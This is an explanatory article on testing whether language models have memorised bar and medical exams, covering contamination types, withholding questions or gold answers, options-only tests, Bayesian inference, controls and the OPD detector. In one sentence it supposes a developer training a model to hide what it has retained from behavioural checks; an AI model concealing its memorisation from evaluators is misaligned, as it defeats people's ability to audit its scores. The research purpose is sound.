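# Withholding inputs to test whether language models have memorised professional exams

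## What contamination is and what an exam gives a model to work with

A language model is a program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce new text. Developers and researchers often test these models with exams written for people, including bar exams for lawyers and licensing exams for doctors. A model may score well because it applied the law or the medicine to the facts in the questions, or because it memorised the answers during training. A memorised answer is poor evidence of how the model would handle a new client or patient.

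*Contamination* is the presence of test material, or close copies of it, in a model's training data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) describe a case from programming in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*. OpenAI reported strong results for GPT-4 on problems from the contest site Codeforces and claimed there was no contamination. In a later check, the model solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. The sample was small, but a drop from all to none is hard to explain by chance.

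One way to look for contamination behind an exam score is to withhold something the model would normally receive, such as the question, the statute, the marking rules or the official answer, and measure what the model can still do. Interpreting the result requires knowing something about what may have been in the model's training data and what the exam itself supplies.

### What can reach a model in training

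Tests of memorisation on professional exams need to distinguish two kinds of prior knowledge. *Item contamination* means that the model's training data included a particular exam question, its answer or both. It can take three forms (the question alone, the question with its answer, or a reworded or translated copy). *Doctrinal familiarity* is a fourth case, in which the model learned the public law, standards or textbook material behind the exam during training but did not see the question itself.

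If a law school posts a past paper without solutions and the page ends up in the training data, the model has been trained on the questions without the answers. Researchers disagree about whether this counts as contamination. Li, Guerin and Lin (2023), in *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, call it "input contamination" and say it can still give a model an advantage. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, define contamination as a leak of information that signals the correct answer to at least one test item. They therefore exclude questions without answers, though they grant that exposure to them will probably raise scores. The wider definition is more useful for exams, because a model that has memorised the wording of a question may be able to fill in whatever part an experimenter removes.

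A past paper with its solutions is a more obvious problem than the questions alone, since the model can memorise each question with its answer. It also seems to be more common. Li and colleagues searched online for the questions in MMLU, a widely used English benchmark compiled from academic tests, and C-Eval, a similar Chinese benchmark. They found question and answer together for 24.3% of MMLU and 40.6% of C-Eval, and the question alone for only about 5% of each. Models gained up to 14% in accuracy on the contaminated part of C-Eval but almost nothing on that of MMLU, so finding an exam question online does not show that a model benefited from it.

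Rewording makes a copy harder to spot. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) use the term "semantic duplicate" for a training text that words a test item differently but poses the same task, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, which is public, and found semantic duplicates for every problem in one set of programming exercises and for about 76% of another. They also trained the model further on duplicates of half the items in a set of reasoning puzzles, and accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the other half. If the same holds for exams, training on a book of reworded past questions could raise a model's score on questions from the same exam that appear in no book. The further training did not raise accuracy on a related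 set of puzzles, but this is a weak comparison because the model scored near chance on that set to begin with.

Translation works in much the same way. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, trained four small models on Arabic versions of MMLU test questions and then tested them in English. All four improved. Mistral's score rose from 57.7% to 69.0%, but Qwen's rose only from 55.3% to 58.1%. Two common detection techniques, applied in English, mostly missed the exposure. The training was far more concentrated than the exposure a model would get from ordinary web text, so the experiment is better evidence that the effect can occur than of its usual size.

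The remaining case is a model that has read the civil code, the leading cases and a textbook or two, but has never seen the question. Palavalli and colleagues do not count this general knowledge as contamination, and they regard it as essential for questions that a model must answer without reference material. Human candidates prepare in the same way. But familiarity with the law and exposure to the question can produce the same right answer, and even a controlled experiment may fail to separate related effects. Palavalli and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, extra training on test items for summarising texts, and it did about as well as it did after extra training on other items from the same datasets. This result is suggestive at most, because those other items are more like old exam papers than a statute, and GPT-2 is tiny by present standards.

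### Why outsiders cannot search the training data

The usual check is to search the training data for the text of each test question, after standardising capital letters and punctuation. Copies on the web seldom match from end to end, so most developers look for shorter shared stretches, often *n-grams*, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. According to Li and colleagues, the developers of GPT-3 flagged any test item that shared a run of 13 words with the training data. Google's PaLM team flagged an item if 70% of its eight-word runs appeared in the data, and OpenAI looked for a 50-character match for GPT-4.

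Searches of this kind find little besides copies. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several developers' published filters over the semantic duplicates they had confirmed in Olmo 3's data. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. All the filters together removed about 11% for one set of programming problems and under 1% for the other.

A more basic obstacle is access to the training data, which only the developer has for most commercial models. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues reviewed the flagship models of 30 developers and found adequate information about overlap between training and test data for nine. Four of these had open training data, and for the other five the developer had published overlap figures or explained how it filtered out test items. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 disclosure items.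 None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. The companies did worst on the properties of their data (size, languages, subject areas, outside access), earning 15% of the available points on average.

Legislation has so far done little to help someone check whether an exam question was in a model's training data. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content, as Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) explain in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. The template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) is meant to provide a "common minimal baseline". OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the volume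 of text as more than ten trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), names the public web archive Common Crawl, and lists the crawled sites by category. The categories include legal and government resources and document-sharing services, where one would expect to find statutes and past papers, but the document does not show whether a given paper was among them. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is no more specific.

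These two are typical. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, and that most of those using Common Crawl had not stated which version. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the first filings under a similar Californian law as equally general.

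Li and colleagues used a partial workaround to get their figures for MMLU and C-Eval. They put each question and its correct answer into a search engine, then checked whether the resulting pages were in Common Crawl's index. A match shows that a copy was available in an archive many developers use, but not that a particular developer kept that page. The method also covers only the open web. OpenAI also lists private datasets from third parties, users' conversations, text generated by other models, and material it commissioned from "experienced professionals". A web search would miss an exam question in any of those sources.

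Outsiders must therefore infer contamination from the model's behaviour. They can prompt it with the start of a test item and see whether it continues word for word, or measure how much probability it assigns to the item's wording. Zhang and colleagues consider such methods useful but quite limited. For example, a developer could train a model not to reveal what it has retained. Withholding an input also provides behavioural evidence.

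### What an examinee and a judge receive

In an exam, a model can be the *examinee*, which writes the answers, or the *judge*, which grades them. A judge typically works with a *gold answer*, the official or expert-written answer that graders mark responses against. The examinee must not have access to it.

| Input | Examinee | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Question (the facts and what the candidate must decide) | Yes | Yes |
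| Answer options | In multiple-choice exams | Rarely, since a simple script can mark multiple choice |
| Source text or statute | In open-book exams | Sometimes, often only as cited in the gold answer |
| Marking rules | Usually not | Usually |
| Gold answer | No | Usually |
| Candidate's answer | Writes it | Yes |

Designs vary, but the essay exam is fairly standard. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), which covers the Thai bar exam, a model sitting the exam received only the question, while a judge also received the marking regulation, the gold answer and the candidate's essay.

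Contamination usually matters more when a model is the examinee than when it is the judge, because an examinee that has memorised the gold answer can reproduce it instead of reasoning about the law. A judge is normally given the gold answer, so having memorised it makes little difference unless an experimenter withholds it from the input.

### Removing an input and changing one

*Input ablation* means removing one part of a model's usual input and measuring how its output changes. *Perturbation* means altering a part of the input, such as a name, a number or a legal rule, instead of removing it.

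> Section 12 of the Sale of Goods Code provides: "A buyer may reject defective goods within 30 days of delivery." Ms Okafor took delivery of a boiler on 1 March. On 20 March it began to leak because of a manufacturing defect. On 5 April she wrote to the seller to reject it. Was she entitled to do so?
>
> (A) Yes, because she wrote within the period in section 12.
> (B) Yes, because the period runs from the day she found the defect.
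> (C) No, because the period had ended.
> (D) No, because a buyer who has used goods cannot reject them.

The right answer is C, because Ms Okafor wrote 35 days after delivery and section 12 sets a limit of 30. An experimenter could withhold the question and show the model only the four options, or withhold the options and ask the model to answer in its own words. If section 12 were withheld, the model would have to supply the 30-day limit itself. It has no way to know the limit if the code is invented, but if the code is real, it might know the limit from general knowledge of the law, without having seen the exam.

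If the same problem were set as an essay, it would come with a gold answer ("No; section 12 allows 30 days from delivery and she took 35") and perhaps a rule giving two marks for the conclusion and two for applying the section to the dates. A judge without the gold answer has to work out the right result before it can grade anyone. Without the marking rules, it has to decide how many marks to give a correct conclusion that doesn't mention section 12.

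Perturbation changes details of the question but keeps every part in place. If Ms Okafor becomes Mr Lind, nothing of legal importance has changed and the answer is still C. If the letter goes out on 25 March, or section 12 allows 60 days, the answer becomes A, and a model that has only memorised "C" for this question will get it wrong. Unlike ablation, which usually removes something the task requires, a well-made perturbation leaves a complete task with a right answer that the experimenter can work out and that may differ from the published key.

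### Why licensing exams are a hard case

Exam boards and preparation companies publish past papers and model answers widely, and candidates discuss them online. Li and colleagues examined six benchmarks and found the highest rates of contamination in those compiled from academic tests, at 45.8% for C-Eval and 29.1% for MMLU. They attribute this to how freely people share test questions. Winogrande, which people wrote from scratch, had a rate of 1.1%. Rates for the exam-based benchmarks also grew fast between the web archives of 2017–2020 and those of 2020–2023. Most of the questions in these benchmarks are not from licensing exams, but there is little reason to expect bar and medical candidates to share less.

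Developers with access to the training data have also found contamination in some, but not all, of their own exam results. Li and colleagues report that OpenAI's check of GPT-4 on 34 exams flagged more than a fifth of the questions in nine exams and none in four, including the bar exam. The check covered the main training data but not later stages of training, and it looked for 50-character matches, which would miss most paraphrases.

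A licensing exam samples a few dozen or a few hundred points from a large body of law or medicine, and the licensing body infers from the sample that the candidate can cope with the rest. That inference is reasonable only if the candidate could not have known which points would come up, so it fails for one who has already seen the questions. People are more likely to make this inference from a licensing score than from most other test scores, because licensing exams control entry to regulated professions. A result such as GPT-4's pass on the US bar exam is therefore easily taken as evidence of professional competence. Keeping new questions secret solves only part of the problem, because statutes, judgments and clinical guidelines have to be public, and exam boards cannot keep them out of the training data.

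## What can be inferred when a model succeeds or fails without an input

A model that answers an exam item with an input withheld has not necessarily seen the item before, because models can often answer without an input that looks essential. Ablation tests for memorisation rely on the assumption that only a model that had seen the item could do this. Failure without the input also doesn't prove that a model is free of contamination.

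### Ways to succeed without the input

Suppose a model sees the four options for an exam question about Ms Okafor's boiler, but not the question itself, and picks the correct answer, C. It may have memorised the item. It would not need to recall anything about the boiler, since seeing these four options together could be enough for it to recall the letter.

Knowing the law would also help. If the Sale of Goods Code were real, a model that knew section 12 could reject B, which starts the period on the wrong day, and D, which adds a rule the section does not contain. A and C both fit the law, and only the missing dates decide between them. So a model that knew the law but had never seen the item would be right about half the time on questions like this, compared with a quarter of the time for random guessing.

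Someone who knows the subject can answer some items from the options alone. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) describes one from the official question bank for candidates to Ukraine's appeal courts. The question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The right option is to perform "minor everyday transactions", and one of the wrong ones is to perform "various everyday transactions". Someone who knows the civil code can tell, without seeing the question, that only the first is legal language.

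*FictionalQA* (2025) distinguishes sequence memorisation, where a model can reproduce a text from its training data, from factual memorisation, where it has kept the content but not the words. This distinction does not match the one between item contamination and doctrinal familiarity, so checking for exact wording cannot reliably separate the latter two. A model that recites section 12 has memorised a statute, which is legitimate knowledge for a lawyer. If a model learned a past question in reworded form, it may be unable to recite anything.

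The remaining text may also contain cues unrelated to law or medicine, such as the right option being the longest or the odd one out. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) examines the reasoning that models wrote while answering without the question. One model had to choose between a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. It correctly chose the engine, reasoning that the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which also answered the hidden question correctly, the model got it wrong.

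Finally, the model may work out what the question was. In the same study, models often guessed the missing question and then answered it. On a set of school science questions, the guess had the same meaning as the real question in 83% of cases where the model chose the right option and 9% of cases where it chose a wrong one. No guess matched the original word for word, which makes verbatim recall less likely. But a model that had learned a paraphrase of the question could produce the same pattern, and Balepur and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out a leak.

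Researchers disagree about how much of this success comes from memory. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tried to isolate memory by keeping the question and making the options useless. They left the options blank, or printed the right answer beside all four letters, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could do better than guessing. The four models they tested hardly ever did. This is good evidence that the models had not memorised the letters, though the test would not detect a model that had learned the items with the options in a different order.

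Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Question Really Matter?*, came to the opposite conclusion. They trained models on test items and found that accuracy without the question rose with the number of items in the training set. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because showing that training on the test can produce success without the question doesn't establish that it explains the success of models that nobody deliberately contaminated.

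A model that succeeds without an input may also still use that input when it has it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, studied a task in which a model is given one sentence as context and decides whether a second sentence follows from it. They took examples that simple models could solve from the second sentence alone, or from word patterns, and rewrote the context so that the right answer changed. A model with the full text got 75% to 90% of the rewritten examples right for seven of the eight kinds of change, and 42% for the eighth. It had mostly been using the context, even in examples it could have solved without it. Similarly, a model that can answer an exam item from memory may still reason about the facts when it is given them.

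### Ways to fail without the input

A model that fails without the question may not have memorised it, or may have memorised it but need the missing text to recall it. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), GPT-2 continued the prompt "3.14159" with the first 25 digits of pi, but when the prompt was "pi is 3.14159" it gave the first 799. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), a larger model could complete 33% of a sample of its training texts word for word when the prompt contained 50 tokens of the original, and 65% when it contained 450. The question is often the longest and most distinctive part of an exam item, so an *options-only test*, which shows the options without the question, may remove the text most likely to prompt recall.

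The length of the options probably matters too. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) compared prompts of 32, 64 and 128 tokens from memorised texts, with and without other material in front. The added material affected the short prompts more than the long ones. Four full-sentence options would therefore probably trigger recall more reliably than four short ones such as "30 days" and "60 days".

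Some models refuse to answer when an input is withheld. When Ovcharov hid a wrong option and asked GPT-4o to reproduce it, the model refused 81% of the requests. It succeeded on 1.0% of all items and 5.1% of those it attempted, so excluding refusals makes the success rate about five times higher. Cao and colleagues left chat models out of their experiments because such models may learn to reject a prompt that contains no question.

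Some models refuse to answer when an input is withheld. Others can't make sense of the task, and may choose option E when there are only four. A limit on output length can produce similar failures. In Ovcharov's study, DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before it answers, gave no readable letter for 18.0% of one set of options-only prompts. When Ovcharov doubled the output limit, the figure fell to 1.5%.

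Even if a model really fails on every part of an item separately, it may still have memorised the whole. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a dataset to illustrate this. They put one code word in the first sentence of each example and another in the second, and chose the pairs so that the two words together identified the answer but either word alone gave no information about it. A model that saw both sentences could get a perfect score without understanding either. Similarly, a model might recall the answer to an exam item only when it sees the question and its options together.

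### Why the role matters

Success without an input suggests memorisation more strongly when a competent person would have needed that input. Nobody can apply the law to facts they haven't seen, so a model that answers correctly without the question may well have memorised it. The experimenter still needs to rule out the possibility that the model used cues in the remaining text or reconstructed the missing question.

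A judge without the gold answer still has the question and the candidate's essay. An experienced lawyer could work out the right answer from the question and mark the essay against it. A model that grades well without the gold answer may simply know the law, since a competent judge should grade well whether or not it has memorised that answer. Similarly, an examinee that does well in an open-book exam when the experimenter withholds a real statute may already know the law.

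Failure is also harder to interpret when the model acts as a judge. Suppose the gold answer in Ms Okafor's case mistakenly treated her letter as in time. A judge that wasn't given the gold answer would mark down candidates the official examiners had passed, and it would agree with the examiners less often because it had applied section 12 correctly.

A better test of a judge's memory may be to look at features of the gold answer that the law does not dictate, such as an error, a contested opinion or an odd division of the marks. If the judge follows these features without being given the gold answer or the marking rules, they were probably in its training data.

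### Measuring how much survives

Raw accuracy after an ablation is hard to compare across exams, because the score from guessing depends on the number of options. The *retained share* is the part of a model's above-chance accuracy that survives the ablation:

retained share = (ablated accuracy − chance) / (full accuracy − chance)

On an exam of 200 items with four options each, guessing would earn 25%, or 50 correct answers, on average. If a model scores 85% with the full input and 45% with the options only, it gets 120 more correct answers than guessing would in the first case and 40 more in the second. The retained share is therefore (45 − 25) / (85 − 25) = 20/60, or one third.

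If a model scores 45% without the input by recalling some answers and guessing the rest at random, it has memorised about 27% of the exam, because guessing gets a quarter of the remaining items right. If it has other ways to find the answers, it might have memorised none. The score therefore doesn't show that the model has memorised a third of the exam.

The formula also assumes that a model with no useful information scores exactly 25%, which is not always true. In Ovcharov's main set of items, the right answer was A in 29% of cases. Without the question, Llama 3.1 8B answered A to 92% of the items and scored 29.2%. With chance at 25%, its retained share would be roughly a quarter. But choosing A that often would give a score of 28.7% by itself, which leaves half a point for anything the model learned from the options. An experimenter can correct for this by subtracting the score expected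 from the model's letter preference alone, or by moving the right answer to each position in turn and averaging the results.

How refusals are scored can matter just as much. Suppose the model in the worked example refuses one options-only prompt in five and is right on 45% of the rest. If the experimenter leaves out the refusals, the retained share is still one third. If refusals count as wrong, accuracy falls to 36% and the retained share to 18%. In their 2024 study, Balepur and colleagues gave invalid answers the score of a random guess, which here would make accuracy 41% and the retained share 27%. It is safest to report the number of refusals along with the score.

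Now suppose the experimenter writes 200 comparable new items, which the model cannot have seen, and it scores 42% on their options alone. Most of its success on the old exam evidently needs no memory of the items. The gap that contamination might explain is 3 points, and its standard error, a measure of how far it would vary by chance from one sample of items to another, is

√(0.45 × 0.55 / 200 + 0.42 × 0.58 / 200) ≈ 0.05,

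or about 5 points. The gap is smaller than its own standard error. A 95% confidence interval would run from about −7 to +13 points, so the result is compatible with no contamination and also with a fair amount of it.

### How far one result should change a belief

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model is contaminated after a test, based on the probability beforehand and on how often contaminated and clean models succeed. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 0.3 chance that an exam has contaminated a model. The evaluator decides in advance what options-only score will count as success, and expects a contaminated model to reach it with probability 0.8 and a clean one with probability 0.4. The model reaches it. The new probability is

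(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.24 / 0.52 ≈ 0.46.

Out of 100 such models, 30 would be contaminated and 24 of those would succeed, but so would 28 of the 70 clean ones. Success therefore raises the probability of contamination from 0.30 to about 0.46, which leaves the model slightly more likely to be clean than contaminated. Failure would lower the probability of contamination to about 0.13.

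The result depends heavily on how often clean models succeed. If the options contained so few clues that only 5% of clean models reached the threshold, a success would raise the probability of memorisation from 0.30 to 0.87. For a judge model working without the gold answer, the clean rate might be 75%, because most capable models know enough law to grade without it. A success would then raise the probability only from 0.30 to 0.31.

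Failure without an input is weaker evidence against memorisation if a model can recall memorised answers only when that input is present. If half of contaminated models succeed without the question, and clean models succeed 40% of the time, a failure lowers the probability of contamination only from 0.30 to 0.26.

The inference also depends on the probability assigned to memorisation before the test, which should be higher for an exam that is freely available online than for one the board has kept secret.

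### The controls a sound test needs

Controls can replace guesses such as 0.8 and 0.4 with measurements. The most useful control is a set of matched items that the model cannot have seen, with the same subjects, format and difficulty as the exam, and preferably the same writers. Familiarity with doctrine, cues and reconstruction should help about equally on both sets, so a higher score on the exam suggests memorisation.

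It is easy to choose control questions that don't match the trained ones. Cao and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on questions from 15 subjects in MMLU and used 15 other subjects as a control. When the model saw only the answer options, its accuracy rose from 30.8% to 63.1% on the trained subjects and from 27.7% to 36.5% on the control subjects. Memory of particular items cannot explain the rise on the control subjects, so the model probably learned something general about how such questions work. The training may also have taught it facts about the trained subjects, so holding back half the questions in every subject would have been a fairer comparison.

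They also tested a method for detecting contaminated items, using HellaSwag, a set of common-sense questions, as the contaminated set and MMLU as the clean one. The method may have partly detected differences between the two benchmarks rather than contamination. Palavalli and colleagues avoided this problem in their GPT-2 experiment by taking the test and comparison items from the same datasets.

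The second control is a model whose training history is known. A model trained before the exam was published can serve as a clean control. Ukraine published its question bank in July 2024, and Ovcharov used GPT-4o as a clean control because its reported training cutoff (the date after which its training data contains no new material) was October 2023. GPT-4o's options-only score was only 1.2 points above what it would earn from its habit of favouring certain answer positions. But GPT-4o is also weaker than the models that did well, so the difference in scores could reflect ability instead of exposure. A good clean control has to be about as capable as the model under test.

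*The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) describes another approach, which is to screen candidate models with existing detection methods and keep those that appear clean. Such screening is only as reliable as the methods. In *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models*, Samuel, Zhou and Zou (2024) trained Llama-2 70B on known portions of six benchmarks, with worked solutions in place of the original answers, and then applied five detection methods. None produced results that consistently tracked the amount of contamination, and the results mostly conflicted across methods.

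That experiment also shows why a model known to be contaminated is useful. If an ablation test cannot distinguish such a model from the original, a negative result on another model is only weak evidence that it is uncontaminated. Experimenters can contaminate a model themselves. *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (2025) did this by continuing the training of four models on MMLU and HellaSwag. But this training is unusually concentrated, as it was in the experiment with Arabic versions of MMLU, so it will tend to make a test look more sensitive than it is.

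People should also take the exam with the same input withheld. They can score above chance with part of an exam missing, as students did in *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT*, so without a human result it is hard to know whether a model's score is unusual. Ovcharov had no human comparison and could not say how a Ukrainian lawyer would do with only the answer options.

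The people whose scores are compared with the model's need professional training, or they will lack its familiarity with legal doctrine. They also must not have studied the exam paper being used. For a model used as a judge, the comparison group is experienced examiners who grade without the gold answer. A model that outscores the humans may know more law than they do, so its higher score does not show that it memorised the exam.

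Finally, a test needs enough items. With 200 old and 200 new ones, as in the worked example, an experimenter has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 14 points at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the 3-point gap as reliably would take more than 4,000 items in each set, far more than most licensing exams contain. With 400 items, Ovcharov could not distinguish DeepSeek R1's options-only score from chance, but with almost all 8,128, the score was 1.5 points higher than the model's preference for certain answer positions would produce.

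If a small sample happens to contain easier items than the exam as a whole, every model's score will be too high, so testing more models on the same sample does not solve the problem. Ovcharov's 400 items were easier than the full exam, which raised the models' scores by about one point on average.

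## Answer options shown without the question

The options-only test comes from research on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. As Ovcharov recounts, two groups showed in 2018 that models could exploit patterns in the second sentence, called the hypothesis, without seeing the first. Balepur and colleagues (2024) mention similar baselines for reading tests (the passage without the question) and for questions about pictures (the question without the picture).

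Researchers usually took success with only the answer options as a sign that the people who wrote the test had left clues in it. But if a model was trained on much of the web, its training data may also include the test. Cao and colleagues argue that this contamination is the main reason language models can answer without the question. Their experiments show that contamination can have this effect, but leave it much less clear how often it does.

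### People answering without the passage

Psychologists ran a version of this test on people long before language models existed. *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT* (1990) reports two experiments in which 197 college students answered reading questions from the SAT, a US college admission test, without the passages. The students scored well above chance. Those with higher verbal SAT scores did better, and questions that were hard with the passage tended to be hard without it.

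In *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, Powers and Wilson (1993) had verbally able students at eight secondary schools answer, without the passages, reading questions like those planned for a revised SAT, then asked about their strategies. The students most often said that they had looked for answers consistent with the other questions in the set, or had worked out the theme of the missing passage from all the questions and answers. These two strategies led to right answers more often than the others. According to Education Week (1994), the 350 students scored above chance but did worse than 10,000 others who had the passages, by as much as 21 percentage points on some items.

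Researchers disagreed about whether this made the SAT a bad test. Freedle and Kostin (1996), in *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test*, found that people guessed better when they saw more questions about the same missing passage, because they could pool the information. They argued that looking for a coherent theme is also part of ordinary reading, so success without the passage did not make the test invalid. *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, by the psychologists who ran the 1990 experiments, had already answered an earlier version of this argument. A later study of the revised test, *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I*, again found scores far above chance and classed more than 60% of the items as flawed.

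Powers and Wilson's students were answering questions for a test that had not yet been introduced, so they are unlikely to have memorised them. Their success shows that people can reason their way to answers even when an apparently essential input is missing. The comparison with models is loose, because the students lacked only the passage and still had the questions. But their success was linked with verbal ability, so greater ability, rather than contamination, could explain why a strong model gets a higher options-only score than a weak one.

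### Scores on public benchmarks

Balepur and colleagues applied the test to large language models in 2024. They gave four open models a few worked examples, followed by only the options for each new item. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model scored higher than it would have by always choosing the letter that was most often correct. The highest score was 58.5%, from Llama-2 70B on HellaSwag, where a model has to pick the most plausible continuation of a short description. People wrote HellaSwag's right answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style may reveal the answer.

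Cao and colleagues tested 17 open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. All were base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into chat assistants. The benchmarks were MMLU, HellaSwag, the Chinese exam benchmarks C-Eval and CMMLU, and two sets of school science questions, ARC and OpenBookQA. Each model took every benchmark twice, once with the questions and once without. The researchers compared how probable the model found each possible answer rather than asking for a written one, which avoids refusals and invalid letters.

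Most of the models scored well above 25% without the questions. Qwen2-72B passed 50% on four of the six benchmarks. InternLM-2.5-7B scored 74.9% on HellaSwag, compared with 89.2% when it had the full item, so it retained 78% of its margin over the 25% expected from guessing.

Cao and colleagues also report that almost every model kept more than half of its MMLU accuracy. Random guessing alone can produce this result when a model's full score is low. Llama-2-7B scored only 42.6% with the full items, so guessing would have kept 59% of its accuracy. Qwen2-72B scored 82.7% with the full items and 48.8% without the question, so it also kept 59%.

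Some differences between models suggest exposure to the tests. MiniCPM3-4B scored much lower than Llama-3-70B on the full CMMLU items but higher on the options alone, which general ability can't easily explain. Llama-3 models also had much higher options-only scores on English benchmarks than on Chinese ones. Both results would be expected if some models had trained on particular benchmarks, though a model trained on a lot of Chinese exam material might also have learned how Chinese examiners write options.

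Differences between subjects are harder to interpret. In algebra and logic, where the options are often numbers or "true" and "false", all the models scored close to chance. Options like these give a model little to reason from, and they are also poor prompts for recall because the same options may appear in many items.

### Moving and replacing the options

Cao and colleagues tried to rule out two other explanations for the high scores. One was that models prefer certain letters and the right answers happen to fall on those letters. They shuffled the options of every item and reran the options-only test. Average accuracy on ARC went from 38.37% to 38.19%, and none of the six benchmarks showed a statistically significant change.

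A model that had memorised only the letter of the correct answer would have failed the shuffling test, so any memory behind these scores must be of the answer's wording. Balepur and colleagues used prompts that could detect only memory of the letter, which helps to explain why they found no sign of memorisation in 2024.

The other explanation was that models find right answers more likely whatever the alternatives. To test this, Cao and colleagues kept each right answer and replaced the three wrong ones with wrong answers to other questions in the same subject. Qwen2-72B's options-only accuracy fell from 48.8% to 35.3% on MMLU, by 20.7 points to 32.5% on C-Eval, and by 13.2 points to 30.7% on CMMLU. Most models stayed above chance, so this preference accounts for some of their success. Cao and colleagues took the large fall as a sign that models had memorised particular combinations of options.

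A model could show this fall without having memorised the exam. Suppose the boiler item keeps option C, "No, because the period had ended", but the other three options are replaced with ones from questions about auctions, agency and insurance. A model that had memorised the original set would do worse because the set has changed. But a model that was never trained on the item would also do worse, because the options no longer point to a single missing question about rejecting defective goods. It would also lose any clue that came from comparing the original options.

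Balepur and colleagues had found something similar by showing models one option at a time and asking whether it was correct. On ARC and MMLU, models did worse this way than when they saw all the options together, so the researchers concluded that the models were reasoning about the options as a group. Both experiments show that the combination of options matters, but neither can show whether a model remembers the combination or works something out from it.

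### Training models on the test

Deliberate contamination gives more direct evidence. Cao and colleagues took base models that scored close to chance on the options alone and trained them on growing samples of the test (1,000 items, then 2,000, and so on). The correlation between the number of training items and options-only accuracy was 0.94 for MMLU, 0.99 for CMMLU and 0.93 for HellaSwag. When they trained on a whole benchmark and measured accuracy every ten steps, its correlation with training length was between 0.82 and 0.92. By the end, the models scored about as high as the best of the 17 public models.

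These correlations are less impressive than they look. Suppose a model gets 63% of its training items right from the options and 35% of the others. If a fraction *f* of the benchmark was in its training data, its accuracy on the whole benchmark will be

35% + 28% × *f*,

which is a straight line, with a correlation of 1. Any lasting benefit from training on an item would produce a correlation close to 1, whether the benefit was large or small. The correlation also can't show how much contamination there was in the public models, since different causes can lead to the same score.

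The comparison between trained and untrained subjects is more informative. Cao and colleagues trained models on 15 subjects from a benchmark and kept 15 others as a control. On CMMLU, Llama-3-8B's options-only accuracy rose from 33.3% to 62.9% in the trained subjects, but only from 32.0% to 34.4% in the others. If the model had mainly learned general tricks for spotting right answers, both groups should have improved by a similar amount. The MMLU experiment described earlier, with Llama-2-7B, gave a less clear result, because accuracy in the untrained subjects rose by more than a quarter as much as in the trained ones.

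In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model can learn about answer options in general. They trained Qwen3-4B to pick the right answer from the options alone and tested it on items outside the training set. It scored 39% on MMLU, close to the 36.5% that Llama-2-7B reached on subjects it had not been trained on. MMLU-Pro is a harder version in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra wrong answers to bring the number of options to ten. Qwen3-4B scored 41% on it, where guessing would give 10%, and 23% without the special training. Its earlier training data may have included some of these benchmarks, but much smaller models also beat chance after the same kind of training.

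Contamination can therefore raise options-only accuracy by 20 to 30 points in concentrated training, and learned cues can raise it by 10 or more. Either could explain a public model's options-only score of 40% on MMLU.

### A contamination detector

Cao and colleagues turned the options-only test into a method for finding contaminated items, which they call OPD. It works on one item at a time:

1. Remove the question.
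2. Shuffle the options four times to make four versions of the item.
3. Ask the model for the right answer to each version.
4. Label the item contaminated if the model is right at least *T* times.

OPD was tested on a Llama-2-7B model trained on 5,000 HellaSwag items, which were then mixed with 5,000 clean items from MMLU. *Recall* is the share of contaminated items that the method finds, and *precision* is the share of flagged items that are contaminated. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

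| Rule | Recall | Precision | Clean items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right once, in the original order | 78.5% | 73.0% | 29% |
| Right at least 2 times out of 4 | 84.7% | 76.4% | 26% |
| Right at least 3 times out of 4 | 76.6% | 83.0% | 16% |
| Right 4 times out of 4 | 58.3% | 92.1% | 5% |

OPD did much better than an earlier detection method on the same items. But half of those items were contaminated, and precision falls when contamination is rarer. If one item in ten were contaminated and the error rates stayed the same, precision would fall to 56% under the strictest rule and 26% under the rule that requires two right answers, so most items flagged under the looser rule would be clean.

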